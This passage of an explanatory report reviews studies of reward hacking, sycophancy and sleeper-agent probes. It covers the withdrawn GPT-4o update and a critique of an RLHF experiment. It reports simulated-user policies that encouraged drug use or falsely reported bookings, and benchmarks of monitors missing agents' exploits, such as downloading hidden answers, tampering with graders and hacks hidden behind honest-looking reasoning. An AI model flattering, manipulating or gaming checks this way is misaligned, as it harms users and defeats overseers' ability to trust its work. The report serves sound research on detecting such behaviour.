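Measurements of the incorrect programs fit this account. After training, these programs had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow, and more possible paths through the code. They also had fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Fixing such an error improves a program, but it also removes a sign that the program is bad, and these programs still had other errors.

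### A probe that found a planted fault but missed this one

If people can't see the flaw in an output, a detector might find traces of it inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a network computes while processing text. Anthropic researchers had used probes on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its prompt contained a particular trigger.

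The researchers built the original probe from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers either "no" or "yes" when asked if it is a helpful AI. They recorded the model's internal activity on each text and used the difference between the recordings to define a direction in the network's internal space. The probe scored later outputs by how far their activity pointed in that direction. On the sleeper agent, it reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%.

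Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best score. Their version still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did about as well as chance on their own RLHF policy.

One possible reason is that a sleeper agent must register its trigger in order to change its behaviour, so a probe has something definite to detect. A policy rewarded for plausible work may contain no representation that a particular answer is wrong, in which case a probe could not extract one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it covers only one kind of probe on small models, so it is little evidence about detectors of other designs. It does show that a detector's success on a planted fault is weak evidence that it will work on a fault that nobody planted.

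### The reward model that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, in contrast to earlier studies that induced misleading behaviour on purpose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the same conference series that published the original paper.

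They had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback, so they began by rerunning the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. As originally reported, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time, which the original team had not known.

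Chandna and colleagues then read the code and found two problems. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The human evaluators had the whole story on screen.

The policy also had little information to work with, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question unambiguously. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86–88% of the questions. This was a strict standard, and the estimate depends on a model's judgement, though GPT-4o did answer more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

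A policy in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and its reward model can't recognise one, but the policy can still earn more reward by making its argument more convincing. Chandna and colleagues therefore class the experiment among studies that induce misleading behaviour artificially. They would consider both the policy's and the reward model's failings major bugs in a production system.

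Their claim that the original paper never mentions these choices is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the passage is not among them. But the table doesn't show how severely the code shortened the policy's copy, and the main text contains no warning about either problem.

The critics' explanation is also hard to reconcile with the original finding that accuracy on the reading task rose when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward. If that control used the same shortened passages, the policy could still learn something useful from them, or perhaps from the wording of the questions and answers.

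### The rerun with the story restored

Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy write its reasoning before its answer instead of after it, as the original policy had. They gave the reward model new instructions, which described a system that marks whether each quotation appears in the story.

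With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, so reward and accuracy no longer diverged. This suggests that RLHF with a general reward model can teach a policy to read more accurately when both the policy and the reward model have the text.

Because so much had changed, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes part of a change to see what that part contributed. They kept the new model and the new instructions, but shortened the policy's story again and removed it from the reward model's input. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement.

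More surprisingly, reward hacking was already absent in the ablation, even though stories were again missing or shortened. This suggests that the original hacking also required something else, either the older model or the original instructions, although the blog post's summary attributes it entirely to the two story problems. Chandna and colleagues didn't test the model and instructions separately. The check on quotations is one plausible explanation for the absence of hacking, since it would make invented evidence less rewarding.

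The ablation also depends on a narrow definition of hacking, because Chandna and colleagues count a run as hacking only if the training reward rises and accuracy falls. On a question with two options, a policy that cannot tell which is right will score about 50%, so accuracy has little room to fall. Even in the original experiment, it fell by only about two points. If the reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near chance, the run would still count as reward hacking in the broader sense. The arguments might also have become more misleading to people, which only a human study could have shown.

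### What the critics left untested

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They argue that a policy generally has to hack its reward model before it can hack people, so preventing reward model hacking should protect people too. This is reasonable for the version with full stories, where accuracy improved so much. But a policy can be right more often and also more persuasive when it is wrong, and we can't rule that out from accuracy alone.

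They also did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model, which produced the largest rise in false positives. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget was small. They see no reason why this reward model would avoid the same problems, since it had no access to the story even while learning from human verdicts.

They inspected the code for the programming task but did not train a new policy on it. The code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy might learn to write dense code to fit that limit, which could explain some of the loss of readability. But the reward for passing the two easiest tests explains more directly than the limit why a policy would learn to pass people's simple tests while failing the full set. The programming result has therefore lost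 less support than the reading results, although it comes from one training setup and ten evaluators.

### The reply from the original team

The critics contacted the original team before publishing and reported the team's reply. The team regard the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. Their aim was to simulate imperfect supervision, and they neither instructed the policies to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that a policy can hack doesn't mean the researchers intended the hacking. They add that many training frameworks shorten long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same.

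The original team defends withholding most of the story on the grounds that people with little time can't check a long text either. This has some merit, since an evaluator reading 250 words a minute would get through only about 750 words in three minutes, a fraction of a typical QuALITY passage. Still, a person with the passage on screen can look up a quotation, and the reward model could not. The judges in the earlier debate study, which the team cites as a precedent, also lacked the full story, but they had a tool that verified quotations. The argument about limited time also applies only to the judge, so it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the policy, which has to answer the question.

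The two sides also disagree about what "unintended" means. The original team are right that nobody designed these policies to mislead people. But the paper also claimed that the behaviour arises under standard practice, and whether it does depends on how commonly policies and reward models are given so little information.

### How far the findings extend

The faults in the training code concern how the misleading outputs came about, but they don't change what happened when people read them. Evaluators who had the whole passage and were paid to be accurate accepted 65–70% of the trained policies' wrong answers, compared with 41–47% before training. Three minutes was not enough for them to judge these arguments reliably. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so we don't know how much more of either would have been enough.

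It is still unknown how often ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. The rerun suggests that it depends heavily on whether the policy can do the task and the reward model can check the result. Finding the right answer was a good way to earn reward when both models could consult the story, but when neither could, the policy could do little except argue persuasively. Real training data surely includes some prompts where neither condition holds, such as questions that are too hard for the model and too laborious for its raters to check, but neither study estimates how many.

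Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

The evaluators did not discover the problem in either task. Wen and colleagues found it by comparing the evaluators' verdicts with answer keys and full sets of tests, and they warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way. The critics' first clue, however, required no answer key. Anyone who counted how often the policy chose A and B would have seen that its answers hardly depended on the questions, though no single answer could show this. The count worked because the pattern was so crude. A more capable policy could mislead its judges while choosing A and B equally often.

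## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. A model can learn it even from raters who have plenty of time and understand every word of a reply, if they reward replies that please them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried it before the release had liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people too heavily.

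### The release and the withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints began immediately, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's (2025) New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more worrying replies in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), including ones that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

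By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. If developers compare each version only with the one before it, they can miss a fault that grows over several updates.

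### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None was a launch test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

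OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Like the training, this test relied on what users liked, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings through flattery would do well in both. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data, so users may have liked it partly for good reasons.

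Only the expert testers gave a warning. They talk to each new model and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends, and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. According to the newspaper, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees also said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became a formal test finding.

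OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and its positive measurements. It launched the update because the trial users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI knows about the cause

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it confirmed that the update had added the signal from users' ratings and had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, but it offered only an "early assessment" of how the signal had contributed.

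OpenAI's assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It had also seen the memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

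Neither account reports repeating the training without the new signal, which would be the obvious way to test whether it caused the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they don't describe such a test either. The ratings are therefore a plausible main cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery they produced.

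### A fault that users could see and still rewarded

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, hurried judges wanted correct answers but missed the errors. ChatGPT users, by contrast, could read the whole reply and needed no special skill to recognise praise. But a thumbs-up records whether they liked the reply, which may have little to do with whether the praise was deserved or the advice was good for them. More time or expertise would help only if it changed what they chose to reward.

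A single reply is also weak evidence of sycophancy. If a chatbot calls a business plan promising, the plan may really be promising. The chatbot is sycophantic if it would have praised a bad plan too, and checking that requires other conversations. The user who asked about soggy cereal didn't need them, because the idea was obviously bad and the user already knew what an honest answer would be. That knowledge worked like a gold label.

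People who believed the flattery had no reason to complain. In March, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were a sign of the same problem, but the users who sent them were delighted with the product.

The public noticed the April update because it flattered nearly everyone, including people who found flattery ridiculous and posted examples online. If the model had flattered only the people who enjoyed it, those critics would have had far fewer examples to post.

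### Simulated users and the policy that exploited them

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced a policy of this kind some months earlier. They started from Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and optimised it for the approval of simulated users. Another copy of Llama 3 played most of these users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in one of the four tasks, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. They trained the policy on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

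At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval.

| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
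| Advice on trying something risky | The pleasure of having tried it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training despite the model's earlier safety training. The booking task resembles the robot hand because users could not see the booking tool fail. In the therapy task, nothing was hidden from users, who rewarded bad advice because they wanted to hear it.

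Not every user in therapy would realistically reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them gameable in this way. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, supposedly based on earlier chats. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the rest appropriate advice.

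In one comparison, a policy trained with 10% gameable users responded to two versions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small amount would help him get through the working week. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the policy told him to take the drug. When the profile described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family, the policy praised his progress and suggested other ways to stay alert.

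A short calculation shows why the policy needs such cues. Let *p* be the probability that a user is gameable, *g* the rating gained by giving that user harmful encouragement, and *l* the rating lost by giving it to anyone else. Harmful encouragement raises the expected rating only if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If *g* and *l* are equal, *p* must exceed one half. When 2% of users are gameable, the policy therefore needs a cue more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The profiles were designed to include such a cue. Real profiles would be less clear-cut, which should make targeting harder.

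The policy could also target users by cues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, and some profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy learned to target users by colour faster than it had learned to target them by gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. When the two groups had no profiles and identical openings, the policy could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

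Paid raters are somewhat harder to target. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

### Benchmarks and filters that missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues ran the trained policies on two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check whether a user's suggested answer changes the model's answer to a quiz question, and whether the model praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Policies trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users in the therapy task were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test prompts contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

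Reading the policy's conversations would work better, because its advice in the therapy task was plainly bad. But a small sample could miss the harmful ones. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.98⁵⁰). A language model could read far more, and GPT-4o-mini was good at recognising harmful replies in the therapy and political tasks, though it did worse on the subtler steering in the booking and advice tasks. Outsiders would struggle to run this check because it requires conversations like those used in training.

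Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the policy's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the policy safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This filter often helped, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed it. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this even though it was shown the failed booking and instructed to treat hidden errors as deception.

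None of these users were real, and the researchers designed their weaknesses. The experiment shows that ordinary optimisation can find and exploit a small group of users, but it doesn't show how many such users a real product has. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of sampled users. That is far below 2%, and attached users don't necessarily reward harmful advice. But they may chat more than others, which would give them more chances to rate replies.

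### Measuring flattery since the update

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the clearest before-and-after figures. On a fixed set of prompts resembling real conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

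These are OpenAI's own figures. The company had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so some of the improvement on the fixed prompts could come from the model learning what the scoring method overlooks. The results from real traffic are better evidence, but they were preliminary, and OpenAI did not explain how it decided which replies were sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomed the reduction in blatant flattery but warned that training against it could eventually produce flattery that people don't notice.

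A more recent method avoids some of the difficulty of judging a single reply. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tests four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly by presenting the same personal dispute from each side. A model that tells both people they are right has contradicted itself, and evaluators can see this without settling the dispute. The study also compares each model's ordinary chat product with the API that developers use, since results from one may not hold for the other.

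### Changes to the launch checks

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early.

Later documents show some of this in practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. For GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, OpenAI also checked live experiments for signs of this problem. It found no increase in undesirable replies, but said it would investigate disparities between its offline and live results. OpenAI has also developed Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting before release how a model will behave in use, and evaluated it on about 1.3 million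 real conversations with identifying details removed. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now requires some alignment tests before its own staff can use a model, though it introduced these because of Astra's hacking ability.

OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return visits were among the measurements that had favoured the April update.

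## Coding and reasoning models whose records hide the exploit

The ChatGPT users who rated GPT-4o saw only its replies, but people who oversee a coding agent can see much more. An agent is a model that works in steps, issuing commands and editing files, and the software around it records those steps. The record usually contains the task, the commands and their output, and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

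A record of an agent's actions should make exploits easier to find. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports success, its report may look just like an honest one, but the record shows the deletion. Records can be very long, so developers often have another model, called a monitor, read them. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well monitors detect reward hacking, and most of the results are poor. To interpret these results, we need to know who created the exploits and who decided which runs contained one.

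### Where the exploits and the labels came from

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) assembles 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) labels 456 runs by agents on public benchmarks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds HackBench from 169 long runs in which agents did machine learning research. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents artificial prediction tasks with a shortcut they can use or ignore.

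| Source | Records | Origin of the exploits | Human part in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | 517 sessions, 249 honest | A model wrote them to order | Three engineers reviewed the sessions |
| Zheng and colleagues | 456 runs, 142 honest | Agents produced them, some after researchers tried to elicit them | Three annotators reviewed every run |
| Li and colleagues | 169 runs, none honest | A model inserted 128, and agents produced 41 | People audited the 41, and labelled inserted ones only where two models disagreed |
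| Prasad and colleagues | 1,258 runs | Researchers planted shortcuts, and agents chose whether to use them | People labelled 31 runs, and models judged them all |

Deshpande and colleagues used simulated coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' output, working from a list of 54 kinds of exploit. The researchers instructed it to make the exploits subtle but detectable by a careful reader. Automatic checks for realism and detectability then helped select which sessions people would see.

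Three software engineers, each with at least two years of industry experience, independently reviewed these sessions. They judged whether each one was realistic, whether it contained an exploit, what kind it was and how hard it was to find. About 81% of the sessions passed. The engineers' agreement on whether a session contained an exploit had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They rated the difficulty 2.5 on average on a five-point scale, where 2 means a few minutes of review and 3 means about 15 minutes.

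Several of these steps favoured exploits that people can see. The instructions required exploits to be visible, the automatic checks tested for visibility, and the engineers rejected more sessions in subjective categories such as needlessly complex code. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether models can find what a competent engineer would find in 15 minutes. This is useful, but it gives little evidence about exploits the engineer would miss.

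Li and colleagues wanted natural exploits but found too few, because their agents rarely cheated when the instructions prohibited it. They therefore had a model, GLM-5.2, insert cheating commands into existing runs and revise the later output to match. Two other models checked the result. To find natural exploits, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol screen the runs before people audited its findings, so no person could have labeled an exploit that it missed.

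Every benchmark that depends on labellers can label only the exploits that someone thought of and planted, or natural ones that a person or model noticed. An unnoticed exploit may even be among the honest examples, so a monitor that caught it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

Prasad and colleagues partly avoided the problem with a hidden test. In one of their tasks, many rows of data come from the same source, such as a device, and each source shifts the value to be predicted by a fixed amount. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's average value instead of predicting it from the measurements. This gets a good public score but fails on a hidden test with new sources. Like a gold label, the gap between the scores can expose the shortcut even if nobody spots it in the code. But building a test that lacks the shortcut is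 difficult without knowing what the shortcut might be.

### How monitors did on the coding sessions

The detection rate that Deshpande and colleagues report is an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of exploits that the monitor flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. When monitors read one session at a time, GPT-5.2 did best with 45%. This is a very weak result, because tossing a coin would score about 50% on a collection split almost evenly between honest and hacked sessions.

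Monitors failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest session, but it caught very few of the sessions that contained reward hacking, even though it had written the sessions itself.

GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it read ten sessions together and could compare them. Monitors were also better at identifying exploits when most of the sessions in a group were honest. This could be a problem during training, because a policy that learns an exploit will use it in more and more of its attempts, leaving the monitor fewer honest ones to compare against.

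The researchers also distinguish exploits by how much a reader has to understand to spot them. Syntactic exploits leave a recognisable pattern in the code, such as a test rewritten so that it always passes, or a table of the exact outputs that the tests expect. Semantic exploits satisfy the literal request but defeat its purpose. An agent might write a needlessly slow program because the tests ignore speed, or add pages of empty documentation to raise a quality score. No single line of a slow program marks it as an exploit, so the reader has to work out what the user wanted and whether the agent could reasonably have done better.

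After flagging a session, monitors had to describe the exploit. Their descriptions scored between 0.6 and 0.95 in the mainly syntactic categories but between 0 and 0.4 in the mainly semantic ones. These scores cover only exploits that the monitors detected, so they don't measure how many semantic exploits went unnoticed. However, the monitors often dismissed degenerate solutions as ordinary bad engineering, and a more specific prompt made no difference. They had some reason to, since a slow program may just be badly written. The benchmark counts such a program as an exploit because a model deliberately wrote it as one.

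Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both kinds. The comparison favours people because the engineers' review had already removed sessions they could not agree were valid.

Another common error was trusting the simulated user's judgment. Some simulated users failed to recognise the exploit and accepted the work, and monitors cited that acceptance as a reason to call the session honest. Monitors were similarly lenient when the agent openly mentioned a flaw in its own solution.

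### Finding one command in a million characters

The HackBench records are much longer. The median run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the exploit. That command might add the held-out test data to the training set, for example. Monitors had to identify the exact commands that belonged to the exploit. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 of 65%, and six of the eight models scored below 53%.

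GLM-5.2 came last with 32%, although it had inserted most of the exploits itself. Writing an exploit from a description is evidently a different task from finding one in a long record.

An exploit inserted into an originally honest run may be harder to find than a natural one, because the agent's surrounding reasoning contains no hint that it planned to cheat. Or it may be easier to find, because the inserted command may look out of place. HackBench also contains no unaltered honest runs, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor would accuse an innocent agent. A monitor with a high false alarm rate would be hard to use, because people would have to check all its accusations.

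In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, a person who saved time by reading only the opening and the final answer would usually have missed the exploit. The median first attempt at one came 60% of the way through, after a good deal of legitimate work.

### When the record is not enough

In one of those runs, an agent had to group billing records by customer. It found the task's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted groups copied from them. Another agent did the task honestly, using the supplied data. Both received full reward, and the submitted file would not show how an agent had produced it. The record of the first agent's run did help in this case, because it contained the download.

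Another agent had to write a program that generates movements for a two-legged robot. The program it submitted also rewrote the grader's model of the robot, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent wrote only to its own submission and a scratch file. The tampering happened when the grader ran the program, so a list of the agent's actions would not include it. A monitor could find it only by reading the submitted code and understanding what it would do to the grader.

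Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could detect reward hacking from the task description, the agent's record and the final result. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, so it was more likely to flag an honest run than a hacked one.

The paper concludes that the record alone doesn't contain enough information. That may be true, but it doesn't fully explain a score well below 50%, because a monitor with no information could be right half the time by guessing. The score suggests that the monitor was also applying a different standard from the annotators, or that this small sample contained unusually misleading runs. Zheng and colleagues found that existing benchmarks also apply different standards, disagreeing about whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as reward hacking.

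The annotators had more evidence than the monitor. The record showed them what the agent had attempted, the grader's source code showed which attempts could have affected the score, and outcome records showed which ones did. They also used the task's configuration to check whether the environment had made the exploit possible.

BenchShield, the system the paper introduces, gathers this kind of evidence while the agent works. It tracks which protected files the agent could see or change, what the grader read and where the final score came from. Models then examine questions these facts can't settle, such as whether a submitted file does what the task intended.

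The paper compares BenchShield's 96% accuracy with the 36% from the record alone, but the figures come from different samples. The 96% covers only 126 of 144 runs, because BenchShield gave no verdict on the other 18. The exploits in this test were also replays of ones that annotators had already found. BenchShield caught 50 of the 60 replays, gave no verdict on eight and missed two. It also wrongly flagged three honest agents. These good results support collecting more than a transcript, but they don't show how BenchShield would handle an exploit that its annotators had never recognised.

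### Agreement between monitors

A developer without trusted labels might have several models judge the same record and accept their verdict if they agree. In Prasad and colleagues' study, the two main judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of the 1,258 runs, and a third model from another developer agreed with each of them about as often. On average, the two main judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

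The researchers then compared the judges' verdicts with human labels. On 25 runs where the human label and both verdicts were clear, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these runs, but their shared verdict differed from the human label on five. People had mostly labelled difficult cases, so the judges were probably more accurate overall than these figures suggest. But two judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement did not rule out error.

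The coding sessions show the same pattern. Three of the best monitors agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, although the best of them scored only 63% under favourable conditions. In the prediction tasks, the researchers showed the judges each agent's score on the hidden test, which most monitors don't have. That score made many cases easy, which may partly explain the judges' high agreement.

### Exploits that the reasoning does not mention

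Agents in the prediction tasks often wrote about the shortcut they were using. Another model reviewed the 681 runs that both judges classified as hacked and found that the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59% of them. An attentive reader would have had a good chance of catching those hacks.

But what agents wrote could change even when their behavior didn't. In half of the runs, the instructions warned against such shortcuts, which reduced the rate of reward hacking by only about six percentage points. Prasad and colleagues also compared matched pairs of runs in which an agent hacked both with and without the warning. The agent described its method as invalid in 9.7% of these runs without the warning and 26.5% with it. Here the records became more candid, but a change in the opposite direction would remove the evidence from the text and leave the exploit in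 place.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) call an exploit implicit when the chain of thought looks like honest work. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one version of a maths task, the correct answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. For example, a question about the triangles formed by the corners of a cube began with "24", the correct answer. In another version, the grader accepted any negative number. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the grader accepted any program containing the word "else".

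On the cube question, the trained model first reached a wrong number, then appeared to correct itself and arrived at 24. It could give that answer long before the correction, but a reader would see a plausible calculation with a mistake that the model caught in time.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues detect such cases by measuring how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. Their premise is that using a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem. The test has five steps:

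1. Save the full reasoning that the model wrote for a question.
2. Cut the reasoning at several points, and at each one add markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answers with the training reward, including any loophole it contains. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each point and took the average.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep, and measure the area under the curve.
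5. Flag the response if this area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

Suppose two models give the same correct answer to a maths question, and each forced answer earns either 0 or 1. Averages over five answers might look like this:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
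| Model that copies a disguised answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines. For the first model, this gives 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1/2) = 0.275. If the average area before training was 0.35, the test would flag only the second model. Both models earn full reward with their complete reasoning, so the reward alone could not separate them. Reasoning length would not separate them either, because a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. In the experiments, length changed similarly for hacking and non-hacking models.

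The test uses only the training reward, so it doesn't require a gold label. It also doesn't require anyone to know what the loophole is. Wang and colleagues grouped questions by their scores, examined the text of each group, and identified the loopholes they had planted.

### Results against a monitor that reads the reasoning

To measure accuracy, the researchers needed to know which responses were hacked. When the prompt contained a disguised correct answer, they replaced it with a wrong one. If the model then failed, it had been relying on the disguised answer. For faulty graders, they scored the same response with a grader that had no loophole.

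The truncation test was compared with monitors that read the reasoning and followed a written rubric. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for programming, much larger than the models they monitored. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on questions with the answer in the prompt. On maths, the truncation test reached an F1 close to 1, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The programming monitor did badly because the model wrote plausible explanations for solutions it had copied.

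The monitor also performed poorly on the maths grader that accepted negative numbers. One model calculated that some books could be arranged in 115,200 ways, then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. Its reasoning was ordinary mathematics, so a monitor that checked for suspicious reasoning found little. The truncation test caught the exploit because the model already gave negative answers when it was forced to answer early in its reasoning. Few people who looked at the final answer would be fooled, though, because books can't be arranged in a negative number of ways.

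The experiments are strong evidence that reasoning can look honest when the answer comes from a loophole. They are weaker evidence about how the two methods compare today, because the monitors were 2024 models and a newer one might detect more. The loopholes were also very simple, and each let the model earn the reward with almost no work, which is when the truncation test should do best.

### Innocent reasons for early success

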